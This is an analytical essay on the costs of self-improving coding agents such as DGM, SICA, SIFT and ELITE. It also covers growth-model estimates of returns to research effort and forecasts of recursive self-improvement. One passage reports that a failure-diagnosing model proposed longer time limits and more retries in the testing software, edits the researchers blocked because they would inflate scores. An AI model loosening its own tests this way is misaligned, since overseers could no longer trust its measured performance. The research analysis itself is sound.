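In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026) measured the costs of writing a modification and testing an agent separately on Polyglot. Writing a modification with GPT-5 mini cost $0.12, while testing an agent on 50 tasks with o3-mini cost $6.00, fifty times as much.

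Testing doesn't have to be the largest expense, though. In the DGM's Polyglot run, testing an agent on 60 tasks with o3-mini cost only about $5. Testing all 80 children this way would have cost about $400, perhaps less than having Claude write the modifications. On these assumptions, the run gained 24 points at roughly $40 per point.

### What the recursion cost

Zhang and colleagues put each of their two main control runs at about $10,000, less than half the cost of the full DGM.

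| Version | Cost | Gain on SWE-bench | Cost per point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full DGM | $22,000 | 30 points | $733 |
| Fixed improver | $10,000 | 19 points | $526 |
| No archive | $10,000 | 3 points | $3,333 |
| Full DGM compared with fixed improver | $12,000 more | 11 points more | $1,091 |

Each of the 11 extra points from recursion therefore cost about twice as much as each of the 19 points the fixed improver gained. Points at the top of the range are usually harder to get, so the higher cost alone doesn't count against recursion. But the two runs had equal numbers of iterations and very different budgets, so some of the 11 points may be due to the extra spending.

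One way to equalise the budgets is to stop the full DGM at $10,000, which it would reach around iteration 36 at its average cost of $275 per iteration. The other is to give the fixed improver $22,000, enough for about 176 iterations at its average of $125. The fixed improver would then produce about 57 working children instead of 26. If their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 57 would beat the best of 26 by about three points, leaving most of the gap in place. But this calculation ignores any improvements that could build up over the additional 96 iterations, and a real run is needed to check it.

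Comparing methods at equal dollars is also imperfect, because under the DGM's staged testing, a method that produces better agents costs more to test. The extra tests make the scores more precise but don't create new agents. A fair comparison would give both methods the same search budget and fund a final test separately.

Zhang and colleagues answer the cost objection by arguing that a method that can keep improving is preferable to one that stalls, even at a higher price. That would be a good reason to pay $1,091 a point if the DGM did keep improving, but they leave open whether it would. They add that autonomous search may be cheaper overall, because companies pay expert engineers to build the leading agents. Nobody has added up those salaries, and OpenHands, which scored one point higher with the same model, is free to download. They also predicted that cheaper models would make such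 runs affordable, and that prediction has held up very well.

### How later runs became cheaper

Robeyns and colleagues paid about $7,000 to run SICA for 15 iterations on four benchmarks. SICA's best SWE-bench score rose by 36 points, which works out to about $194 a point if the whole cost is assigned to that benchmark.

Fu and colleagues report that the HGM, which stops testing weak agents early, takes 347 CPU-hours on Polyglot with a small Qwen model solving the tasks. Their own system, SIFT, takes 224 CPU-hours in the same setting, which they say is a tenth of what the DGM needs.

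SIFT saves by using a language model's opinion before it has test results. A new agent first takes four easy tasks, which catch broken code. A judge model then reads the agent's source files next to those of an existing agent and picks the better one. It does this for up to ten strong agents in the archive, at about $0.044 per comparison, so a full round costs $0.44 where a 50-task test costs $6.00. The system turns the wins and losses into a ranking and chooses parents by

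P(i) ∝ exp(−α·r_b(i) − β·r_a(i) − η·log(1 + v_i))

Here r_b is agent i's rank according to the judge, r_a is its rank by test score, and v_i is the number of times it has already been a parent. The constants α, β and η set the weight of each part. The search gives an untested agent its parent's score, so it can build on that agent immediately. It also tests promising agents first.

Most of the saving in time comes from modifying and testing agents in parallel, and a smaller part from letting untested agents have children. The judge also seems to save on tests. One run with o3-mini cost $86.80 for 20 children, including $15.70 for the judge. At the listed prices, what remains would pay for 11 or 12 full tests, not 20. (Elsewhere in the paper, Fu and colleagues describe what appears to be the same result as a 30-step run costing $150.)

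The judge is useful but far from perfect. Among 50 agents, the rank correlation between its ranking and the Polyglot scores was 0.68 when it read whole files, but 0.40 when it read only the edits. In a search on Terminal-Bench, the agent that the judge ranked highest solved 36.7% of the full benchmark on average. The agent with the highest score during the same search solved 28.1%, slightly less than the starting agent's 29.2%. That is one search, but it fits the winner's curse. Choosing an agent by its score on noisy tests can cost more than having a judge read the code and still produce a worse choice. The judge in this search was also a stronger model than the one solving the tasks, so some of the skill came from outside the self-improvement loop.

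ELITE goes further and runs no benchmark tests during the search. The reruns by Ren and colleagues show how much that saves.

| Method and model | Task attempts | Hours | Cost | Gain on search tasks | Cost per point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DGM, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 810 | 43.2 | $45 | 26.7 | $1.69 |
| HGM, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 800 | 15.7 | $30 | 28.3 | $1.06 |
| ELITE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 4.9 | $8 | 25.6 | $0.31 |
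| DGM, Qwen-3.7-Plus | 820 | 48.3 | $125 | 16.7 | $7.49 |
| HGM, Qwen-3.7-Plus | 800 | 19.7 | $90 | 15.0 | $6.00 |
| ELITE, Qwen-3.7-Plus | 0 | 7.4 | $20 | 12.3 | $1.63 |

With DeepSeek, ELITE spent $8 on about 80 attempts at self-modification, or ten cents each. The DGM spent $45 and made about 25 attempts. At ten cents each, those attempts would cost $2.50, leaving 94% of the DGM's spending for testing.

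### Why the price fell from $733 to under $2

Both the $733 and the $1.69 figures are for the DGM, and the method hardly changed between them. The 430-fold saving must therefore come mainly from something other than more efficient self-improvement.

The total cost fell by a factor of about 490. The original run made perhaps 3,700 task attempts and the rerun made 810, which accounts for a factor of between four and five. The remaining factor of more than 100 comes from the cost per attempt, which dropped from $5.83 to about five cents because of changes in models and token prices, not because of any self-improving agent. Token prices also explain why the Qwen rerun cost almost three times as much as the DeepSeek rerun despite using fewer tokens.

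The rerun also used a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where its starting agent was so easy to improve that the early points were bound to be cheap. With DeepSeek, the DGM cost $45 and produced no gain on Verified. ELITE cost $8 and gained 9.3 points there, or $0.86 a point. That price is more useful to someone who wants a better coding agent and doesn't care about those particular 60 tasks.

Comparing results within one column of the reruns is much safer, and suggests that dropping the tests cuts the cost per point by a factor of three to five.

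### Costs that come after the search

A higher-scoring agent can also cost more to run on every later task. Zhang and colleagues report that the DGM's better agents cost more to run than the first one, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. One edit in the best agent's lineage adds to the cost by making the agent discard any patch that is empty or changes only test files and try again, for up to three attempts in all. The best agent solves 2.5 times as many tasks as the first, so it costs less per solved task only if running it on a task costs less than 2.5 times as much.

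SICA's utility function counts cost and speed, and the average cost per problem fell from $1.91 at the start to $1.70 at the end, even though token use rose by a quarter. In Fu and colleagues' runs, by contrast, the model that diagnosed failures sometimes suggested longer time limits or more retries in the testing software. Fu and colleagues blocked these edits, which would have raised scores by loosening the test.

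If extra attempts explain part of a gain, the money could instead go toward running the first agent more often, without modifying it. One pass over the DGM's 200 tasks costs about $1,170, so $22,000 would buy almost 19 attempts at each. Nobody has reported how the DGM compares with this alternative. More attempts can help a lot, and Bjarnason and colleagues estimated that five attempts would raise one agent's share of solved tasks from 34.4% to 52.9%.

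Those extra successes are useful only if something can pick out the right patch. The official tests can do this on the search tasks, and the DGM's search uses them too. A new task may have no such tests. The user also has to pay for all the attempts again on each new task, whereas an evolved scaffold can be reused. Suppose one attempt by the evolved agent is as likely to succeed as five by the first agent, and each attempt costs the same. The evolved agent then saves four attempts, or $23, per task, and the $22,000 search pays for itself after about 940 tasks. This holds only if the scaffold is also better on tasks outside the search.

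### Scaffold search against more attempts

Wang, Zhu and colleagues ran this kind of comparison in July 2026, using AHE instead of the DGM. They gave each method five attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. All methods started from the same minimal scaffold and used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts. Sequential refinement makes them one after another and lets the agent read a summary of its previous attempt. AHE uses each round of attempts to produce a new scaffold shared by all the tasks. The last method, called harness scaling, rewrites the scaffold separately for each task.

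In one version of the experiment, the agents never saw the official tests and had to rely on their own judgment. In the other, they received the test results and could use them to find a successful attempt. The table shows averages across the three models.

| Use of the budget | Tasks solved without official tests | Tasks solved at least once in five attempts, with official tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
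| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| AHE, one scaffold for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling, one scaffold per task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

A single attempt with the starting scaffold solved about 68%. Without the tests, AHE finished slightly below that, and it lost more than five points on GPT-5.4. With the tests, it reached 79.0% over five attempts, but the evolved scaffold averaged 69.7% on a single attempt. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from trying five times, which parallel sampling does without rewriting the scaffold.

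The budgets were equal in attempts but not in dollars, because AHE also runs one agent to analyse the logs and another to rewrite the scaffold. Equal spending would probably have made AHE look worse. The result shows that a gain over one attempt by the starting agent is too easy a test. It doesn't prove that 80 iterations of the DGM would lose to repeated sampling, since AHE ran for only five rounds and has no archive. The argument from reuse doesn't help AHE here either, because its scaffolds gained nothing on average on held-out tasks.

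In games, the result was the opposite. On ARC-AGI-3, letting GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite its scaffold during play raised its score from 21.1 to 38.2 for the same 2,000 moves, a gain of 81%. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 79%. In five strategy and adventure games from the EdgeBench benchmark, each method had 12 hours per game. Rewriting the scaffold raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. These agents started from Claude Code and Codex, so they weren't just repairing a crude scaffold. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that scaffold search helps when a task is unfamiliar, leaves a lot of room for improvement and gives detailed feedback. However, methods given the same number of moves or hours can still use different numbers of tokens.

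### What a cost curve would have to show

If capability growth compounds, improvements of the same size and difficulty should get cheaper over a single run. Their cost has to include the child agents that failed, and the model and token prices have to stay fixed. SICA's published scores allow a rough estimate of this trend, assuming each iteration cost an equal share of the $7,000.

| Iterations | Spending | Rise in best SWE-bench score | Cost per point |
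| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 3 | $1,400 | 5 points | $280 |
| 4 | $470 | 16 points | $29 |
| 5 to 9 | $2,330 | 9 points | $259 |
| 10 to 14 | $2,330 | 6 points | $389 |
| 15 | $470 | 0 points | – |

After one very cheap jump, points became more expensive. Compounding wouldn't be expected to produce that pattern, but the pattern doesn't rule it out, because later points may be harder to gain and, with 50 tasks, a single lucky score can change a whole row. A falling cost per point would be more informative, because it would have occurred despite any increase in difficulty. Researchers could remove difficulty from the comparison by running a swap test and recording how many dollars each improver needs to raise the agent's held-out score by, say, five points.

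In a system like the DGM, the testing bill would also hide much of an improver's progress. If writing a modification costs m, testing it costs t, and a share h of the children are useful, the average price of a useful child is

(m + t) / h

In the SWE-bench run, m + t averaged $275, of which m was perhaps $6, so writing the edits for free would save only about 2%. Only a higher h would make a large difference. The full DGM produced a larger share of working children than the fixed improver, but each working child cost about $540 instead of $385 because testing costs rose proportionally more than that share. Working children aren't necessarily useful, so this doesn't settle whether the DGM's improver became more economical.

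ELITE is a better case to examine because almost all of its spending goes to the improver's own work. In the DeepSeek run that Ren and colleagues traced, at an average of $0.80 per generation, the first two generations gained 21.7 points for $1.60, or about seven cents a point, and the remaining eight gained 5.0 points for $6.40, or $1.28 a point. The later gains were probably harder to find, so the price of an accepted successor is a fairer measure. It was about $1.60 both before and after the agent became a much better coder.

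## Estimating returns to research effort from a run

ELITE's steady cost per accepted successor could mean that the improver had not got better, or that a better improver was working on harder problems. Economists face the same ambiguity when they compare what a country spends on research with what it gets in return. They use a growth model that separates the two effects and expresses their balance as one number, the returns to research effort, r. If research effort grows in proportion to the results it produces, progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1.

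### The growth model

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, describe the model, which goes back to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. With slightly different symbols, it is

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the quality of a technology (software, in this case), R is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ determines how much extra effort speeds up progress at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling them multiplies the speed by only about 1.4, because they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With effort held constant, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. Sunehag cites a study by Bloom and others that found rising research effort and falling research productivity in many industries,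 which is consistent with a positive β.

Suppose a team starts from almost nothing and works with constant effort for a time t. Solving the equation gives

A = (βθ × R^λ × t)^(1/β)

If the team works for twice as long, A doubles 1/β times. If it puts in twice the effort over the same time, A doubles r = λ/β times. Since λ is normally at most 1, r is normally at most 1/β.

In an automated laboratory, better software could increase research effort, for instance by letting the same computers run more copies of an AI researcher. If R grows in proportion to A, the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises with A if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above 1. For example, if λ is 0.75 and β is 1, then r is 0.75 and each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 16%. If β is instead 0.5, then r is 1.5 and each doubling raises the growth rate by 19%.

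If r is above 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date in the equation. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because each trip around the feedback loop takes time. Growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. The 40 rounds of the DGM's SWE-bench run took roughly eight hours each. If rounds kept taking that long, growth could be faster than exponential, but A could not reach infinity at a finite date.

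### What one run can identify

Now take a run in which the improver and the number of edits per round stay the same. If A₀ is the quality of the first agent, then after t iterations

(A / A₀)^β = 1 + t/s

where s is the number of iterations that the same process would have needed to produce the first agent. λ does not appear in this formula. It affects the speed of the whole run, but so does θ, and a run with constant effort cannot separate the two. To find λ, researchers need runs with different amounts of parallel effort. A single run can reveal at most 1/β, which is the number of doublings of A divided by the number of doublings of total work:

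1/β = log₂(A / A₀) / log₂(1 + t/s)

In the DGM's SWE-bench run, the score rose from 20% to 50% over 80 iterations, so the odds of success rose from 0.25 to 1, or two doublings. The calculation also requires s, which nobody has measured. Zhang and colleagues kept the first agent simple on purpose, which suggests that s is small. But even a simple agent needs working tools and a loop that passes commands and results back and forth. The DGM could not have written these itself, because it needs an agent that can edit code before it can begin.

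The table shows 1/β for three guesses at s and three ways of measuring quality. The choice of scale matters here for the same reason it affects whether a curve seems to accelerate.

| Earlier work embodied in the first scaffold | A = odds of success | A = success rate | A = 1 / failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 iteration | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 20 iterations | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 80 iterations | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.68 |

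The estimates differ by a factor of almost twenty, although they all come from the same two scores. 1/β exceeds 1 when s is above 27 iterations with odds, 53 with the success rate, and 133 with the inverse of the failure rate. If λ is no greater than 1, a 1/β below 1 would rule out an r above 1. A larger 1/β would not establish that r is above 1, because r also depends on λ. If λ were 0.5, for example, even the 2.0 in the bottom row would give an r of only 1.0.

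In principle, the shape of the curve could provide an estimate of s to replace the guess. In this model, the second doubling of A takes 2^β times as many iterations as the first. With odds as the measure, the first doubling would bring the DGM's score to 33%, at about iteration 8 if s is 1, iteration 25 if s is 20, and iteration 33 if s is 80. A good curve could easily rule out an s of 1. Values of 20 and 80 are much harder to tell apart, because halfway through the run the predicted scores are 39% and 36%, a gap of about one standard error on 200 tasks. The running best also moves in jumps, so one lucky agent can shift the timing of a doubling by many iterations.

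SICA's published scores show how sensitive this estimate is to a few task results. Its odds of success took four iterations to double and five more to double again, which gives 1/β of about 3.1. If the agents from iterations 9 and 10 had each solved two fewer of the 50 tasks, the second doubling would not have come until iteration 14, and 1/β would be 0.76.

### When the improver changes during the run

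These calculations treat effort as constant, but a later DGM agent may achieve more per iteration than the first one. The control run fits this assumption better because its improver is fixed. Its odds rose from 0.25 to 0.64, or 1.35 doublings, and the three estimates of 1/β fall to 0.21, 0.58 and 1.35.

The two runs can also be combined. Both began with the same agent and the same improver, so in this model their initial growth rates should have been equal. If the full DGM's entire gain over the control came from a better improver, and if effective effort rose as a power of A, then the full run's growth rate changed by a fixed percentage with each doubling of A, which the table shows.

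| Earlier work embodied in the first scaffold | A = odds of success | A = success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 iteration | −86% | −95% |
| 20 iterations | −38% | −56% |
| 80 iterations | +2% | −7% |

Growth slows in five of the six cases and barely speeds up in the other. On these assumptions, the better improver partly or fully made up for ideas getting harder to find, but did little more than that even in the most favourable case. The result is uncertain because luck and the full DGM's larger budget may explain part of the gap between the two runs. Still, this calculation is closer to a test of compounding than an estimate of 1/β alone, because it can show whether the feedback was strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty.

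### Estimates from longer histories

Economists have decades of data instead of a two-week run, but they face similar problems. Their simplest method applies when quality (A) and effort (R) both grow at steady rates. R^λ × A^(−β) must then be constant, so r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. In the United States between 1948 and 2014, total factor productivity, a measure of how much an economy produces from given labour and capital, grew by 1.41% a year. Research input grew by 5.15% a year, which gives an r of 0.27. Bloom and others got 0.32 from the same data, and Erdil and colleagues, who fitted a model with random fluctuations, got about 0.25.

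The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because productivity and research input rose together so closely (correlation 0.974). As a result, 67 years of data provide about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent observations would. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that λ is zero, which would mean that this measure of research input has no effect on productivity. The estimates of r are reasonably precise only if we assume that research input does have an effect.

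The choice of scale is a problem here too. Erdil and colleagues propose using the model with a measure that should eventually grow exponentially when research effort does. This rules out a success rate, which cannot exceed 100%. Odds have no upper limit, but nobody has shown that they would grow this way. For the chess program Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues apply their rule by converting playing strength into software efficiency, the factor by which a new version cuts the computing power needed to play equally well.

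Software efficiency is also the usual measure for AI research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether AI that fully automated AI research could make software progress accelerate without more computing power. Forethought, which published the paper, says in its summary that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, roughly estimate about a 60% chance of a software explosion compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of it compressing more than ten years.

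Davidson and Houlden write that both papers draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and others published in 2024, apparently those in *Estimating Idea Production*, so the papers are not independent confirmations. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) consider that study's evidence imperfect and mixed, with an r above 1 possible but not established.

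### A calibration for AI laboratories

An r above 1 produces acceleration only if research effort keeps pace with software quality. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, drop that assumption and split the feedback into three links. By their condition, progress in AI accelerates without growth in outside inputs, such as human staff and computing power, if

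r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to software efficiency) > 1

Each response is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%.

They estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. By one estimate, software efficiency triples every year, and staff and computing power at leading laboratories have also grown about threefold a year, which gives r = 1. For the last link, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The ECI rises by about 4.5 points when training compute doubles, which corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5 on their scale. They assume that more efficient software has the same effect as more compute. The condition is then met if each additional ECI point makes research at least 15% more productive, since 1/6.5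 is about 0.15.

The middle link is the hardest to measure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, which is a gain of 9% per point when spread over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain, the top of that range, would be 4% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but appears to be getting stronger. An average over 16 points can obscure a recent rise.

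This conclusion depends on r being 1. The same paper lists other estimates of how fast software improves, and the table shows the results of the same calculation with some of those estimates and everything else unchanged.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r | Research gain needed per ECI point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (the value they use) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
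| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough to meet the condition. With a gain of 4%, the condition fails in every row. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold lately, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. As with the DGM, whether the estimate meets the condition depends on quantities that nobody has measured well. In a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say the most uncertain link is the effect of AI capability on algorithmic progress.

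A more direct measurement comes from agents that tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors' work costs roughly $2,500 per 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps with the harvest but only picks the low-hanging fruit. In the growth model with a constant β, progress slows but never stops, so a real plateau would mean that β rises during the run or that the search has hit one of the ceilings that also limit scaffold search. However, the plotted curve comes from a single run, in which the agents did not improve themselves.

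### Can research labour replace computing power?

In these arguments, people disagree most about what happens when AI multiplies the number of researchers but the laboratory's computers stay the same. Some expect progress to stall because testing new ideas requires compute. Others expect a much larger research force to get more out of each experiment by choosing more carefully what to test and learning from smaller trials.

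Whitfill and Wu express the disagreement through the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, σ. If σ is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute. If it is below 1, scarce compute eventually limits research, however many researchers there are. They assume an AI that can fully replace human researchers, so that better software means more researchers, and derive the conditions for explosive growth.

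| Compute and labour | Condition for explosive growth |
| --- | --- |
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | r > 1 |
| In between (σ = 1) | r > 1/(1 − γ) |
| Complements (σ below 1) | β < 0, so that ideas get easier to find |

Here γ is the weight of compute in research. If γ is one half, r has to exceed 2. The condition in the last row is so demanding that meeting it would let a constant human workforce set off an explosion without any AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, so in their view whether an explosion happens depends almost entirely on σ.

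To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of compute and staff between 2014 and 2024, as compute got cheaper relative to wages. The laboratories bought far more compute per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58 and makes compute and labour look like good substitutes. They then counted compute by the number of experiments it would buy at the size of the largest current models. Those models had grown so quickly that each experiment became more expensive, and the laboratories paid for them anyway. This gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

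We cannot tell from the data which count is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company and year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments, which is hard to reconcile with that ratio. An error in the ratio could distort both results unless the true ratio stayed constant. Whitfill and Wu report that their robustness checks gave qualitatively similar results, but in one of them, a different way of calculating compute prices lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just below 1. Both researchers later worked with Cunningham on the 2026 paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

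Eth and Davidson answer the bottleneck argument by pointing out that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so a laboratory with fixed hardware could run more and more of them. Under Whitfill and Wu's second count, however, a useful experiment has to match the latest models. Better algorithms then improve the experiment and the model it has to match in equal proportion, so the number of useful experiments stays the same. The disagreement is therefore about how large an experiment has to be. If AI researchers got steadily better at predicting large-scale results from small trials, fixed hardware would be much less of a limit.

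Past data are little help in estimating how far research could raise capability with fixed compute, because compute has never stayed constant for long. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the world's AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs than for small ones. In an extreme version of this, capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help until A reaches T, and after that capability stays at T² until compute increases. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have more compute every year. With fixed hardware, they would have had reason to look for algorithms that suit small runs, and might have found them. According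 to the note from METR, the evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks is not overwhelming and does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The same question applies on a smaller scale to self-improving agents, where edits are the labour and benchmark tests are the experiments. The DGM's large testing bill fits the bottleneck argument, but ELITE's results on SWE-bench Pro fit the opposing one, because reading and comparing code replaced most of the experiments. Nobody knows whether it could also replace them in research on training new models, where it is much harder to tell from the code alone whether an idea will work.

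### An experiment that would measure r

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, and note that AI labour would make such experiments cheaper. Scaffold search suits these experiments well because researchers can copy the starting agent exactly and set each input separately.

| What the researchers vary | What stays fixed | What they learn |
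| --- | --- | --- |
| Edits per round, such as 1, 4 and 16 | improver, starting agent, tests per edit | λ |
| Length of the run | improver, edits per round | β |
| Edits and tests, separately | improver, starting agent | whether better-chosen edits can replace tests (σ) |
| Early or late improver | starting agent, budget | how much effective effort rises with A |

The first comparison gives λ without any choice of scale, because it only requires knowing when two searches have made equal progress. Suppose a search with one edit per round takes 40 rounds to reach a certain score, and a search with four edits per round takes 16. In the growth model, both have then done the same total effective work, so 1^λ × 40 = 4^λ × 16, and λ is about 0.66.

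Comparing the lengths of successive doublings gives β. If the first doubling of A takes 10 rounds and the second takes 25, then 2^β is 2.5 and β is 1.32. With these made-up numbers, r would be 0.66/1.32, or 0.5. Researchers observe both doublings, so they do not have to guess how much earlier work went into the first scaffold. The improver must stay fixed in these runs, since a better one would shorten the later doublings and make β look too small. The swap test in the last row measures that effect separately.

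Measuring doublings of A requires a scale without an upper limit. One candidate is the number of tokens an agent needs to solve, say, half of a set of held-out tasks. An agent that needs a quarter as many tokens has improved by two doublings. This matches Cunningham and colleagues' definition of software efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed for a given level of capability, so the results would be easier to compare with estimates for AI research. Researchers would also have to repeat each configuration many times, which would be affordable at the cost of ELITE's DeepSeek runs.

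The result would be an r for scaffolds built around one frozen model, which can differ from the r for AI software as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which AI improves only one of two necessary parts. If the costs of the two parts add up, overall efficiency A follows

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose A₁ is the model's efficiency, A₂ is the scaffold's efficiency, and the model and scaffold each account for half of the resources used at the start. Even a perfect scaffold would then only double overall efficiency. The r measured for the scaffold in a search could be well above 1, but overall progress would still be brief, ending when the model accounts for nearly all of the resources still used.

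## From agent curves to forecasts of recursive self-improvement

A better scaffold can improve an agent with a frozen model only up to a limit, but a laboratory can train a new model. Most forecasts of recursive self-improvement are about training new models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, some companies apply the term to any contribution AI makes to improving models, and others only to AI that does so fully autonomously. In the same article, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun points out that recursive self-improvement in the broad sense has been going on for years, because people already use one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. The forecasts concern the narrow sense, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as an AI system autonomously designing and developing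 its own successor.

### What a forecaster would have to assume

To get from a rising archive curve to a forecast of that kind, a forecaster needs four premises:

1. Scaffold loops compound. One swap test found that late improvers beat the initial one, but nobody has shown such an advantage growing over a run.
2. The effect lasts beyond short runs. The longest hyperagent runs went on for 200 iterations, and the head start that experienced improvers had at the beginning was mostly gone by the end.
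3. The effect carries over from scaffolds to model training. The archive-based systems never trained a model, so the evidence has to come from laboratories.
4. No other input holds progress back. Economists disagree about whether computing power would, and laboratories already report other bottlenecks.

The argument works only if all four hold, but its conclusion may still be true if one fails. A laboratory could automate its research even if every scaffold search levelled off after a week, in which case the archive curves would have been the wrong evidence to use.

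Researchers can settle the first two premises with longer runs and more swap tests. Those methods don't settle the inference from scaffolds to model training, because improving a scaffold and training a model have little in common.

| | Scaffold search | Model development |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What changes | prompts, tools, control flow | data, training code, architecture, weights |
| Time for one round | about eight hours in the DGM's SWE-bench run | weeks to months between models |
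| Cost of a test | five cents to $5.83 per task attempt | computing time for a training experiment, up to a full-sized run |
| Clarity of the score | a patch passes its tests or fails | a gain on a small model may vanish on a large one |
| Who makes the next change | the new agent, at once | researchers and the new model together |

The DGM went through 40 rounds in about two weeks. A laboratory that finished a model every two months would need almost seven years to complete 40 rounds. Each new model can bring a much larger gain than a DGM round, since it can raise a benchmark score by 20 points or more without any change to the scaffold. But feedback of 5% per round would be as hard to detect over only ten models as over ten generations of agents.

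The scores differ even more. A scaffold search needs one number, which automatic tests supply. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists what researchers have to do before an idea improves a model: design the change, write evaluations, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and fit the winning ideas into one large run. A failure at any step can hold up the whole process. An agent that is excellent at fixing GitHub issues helps with some of these steps but may not help with the others.

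*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* points out that new weights can raise the limit a frozen model imposes. A better model may also help with every part of research, including choosing what to try. The feedback could therefore be stronger in a laboratory's model development than in any scaffold search, so archive curves may understate the potential for recursive self-improvement as well as overstate it.

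### When AI work reaches the training run

The best-known early case is AlphaEvolve, an agent built on Google's Gemini models that searches for better algorithms. According to Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*, Google reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had sped up a matrix-multiplication routine used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut training time by about 1%. A 23% speedup saves about 19% of the routine's running time, so the routine must have accounted for roughly 5% of training time. Even eliminating that running time would have shortened training by only about 5%.

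This is an instance of Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a process that hasn't sped up limits the pace of the whole. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%. Faster training also makes AlphaEvolve better at finding fast routines only by delivering the next Gemini sooner, and a 1% saving shortens a 100-day run by just one day.

Google DeepMind researchers have since presented Dream-RSI, a framework for reducing the cost of testing. It builds simulators from the records of an agent's earlier searches and tries out thousands of search strategies in them, so that fewer expensive experiments have to be run. ELITE and SIFT also reduce testing on coding benchmarks, by reading code instead of testing it. If Dream-RSI's approach worked for model training, the difference in test costs between the two loops would shrink. However, a simulator built from old searches may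 be wrong about ideas very different from those the searches explored.

Anthropic has a more systematic measurement, a test it repeats with every new model. Claude receives a training program for a small AI model and has to cut its running time as far as it can, and a fixed set of tests checks that the faster version still works correctly. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

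Anthropic warns against reading 52 as a real-world training speed-up, because the figure depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The DGM's crude first agent similarly inflated its gains. Comparing models with each other avoids this problem because they all start from the same code. In that respect the test resembles an improver swap, and it is good evidence that newer models are better at improving training code.

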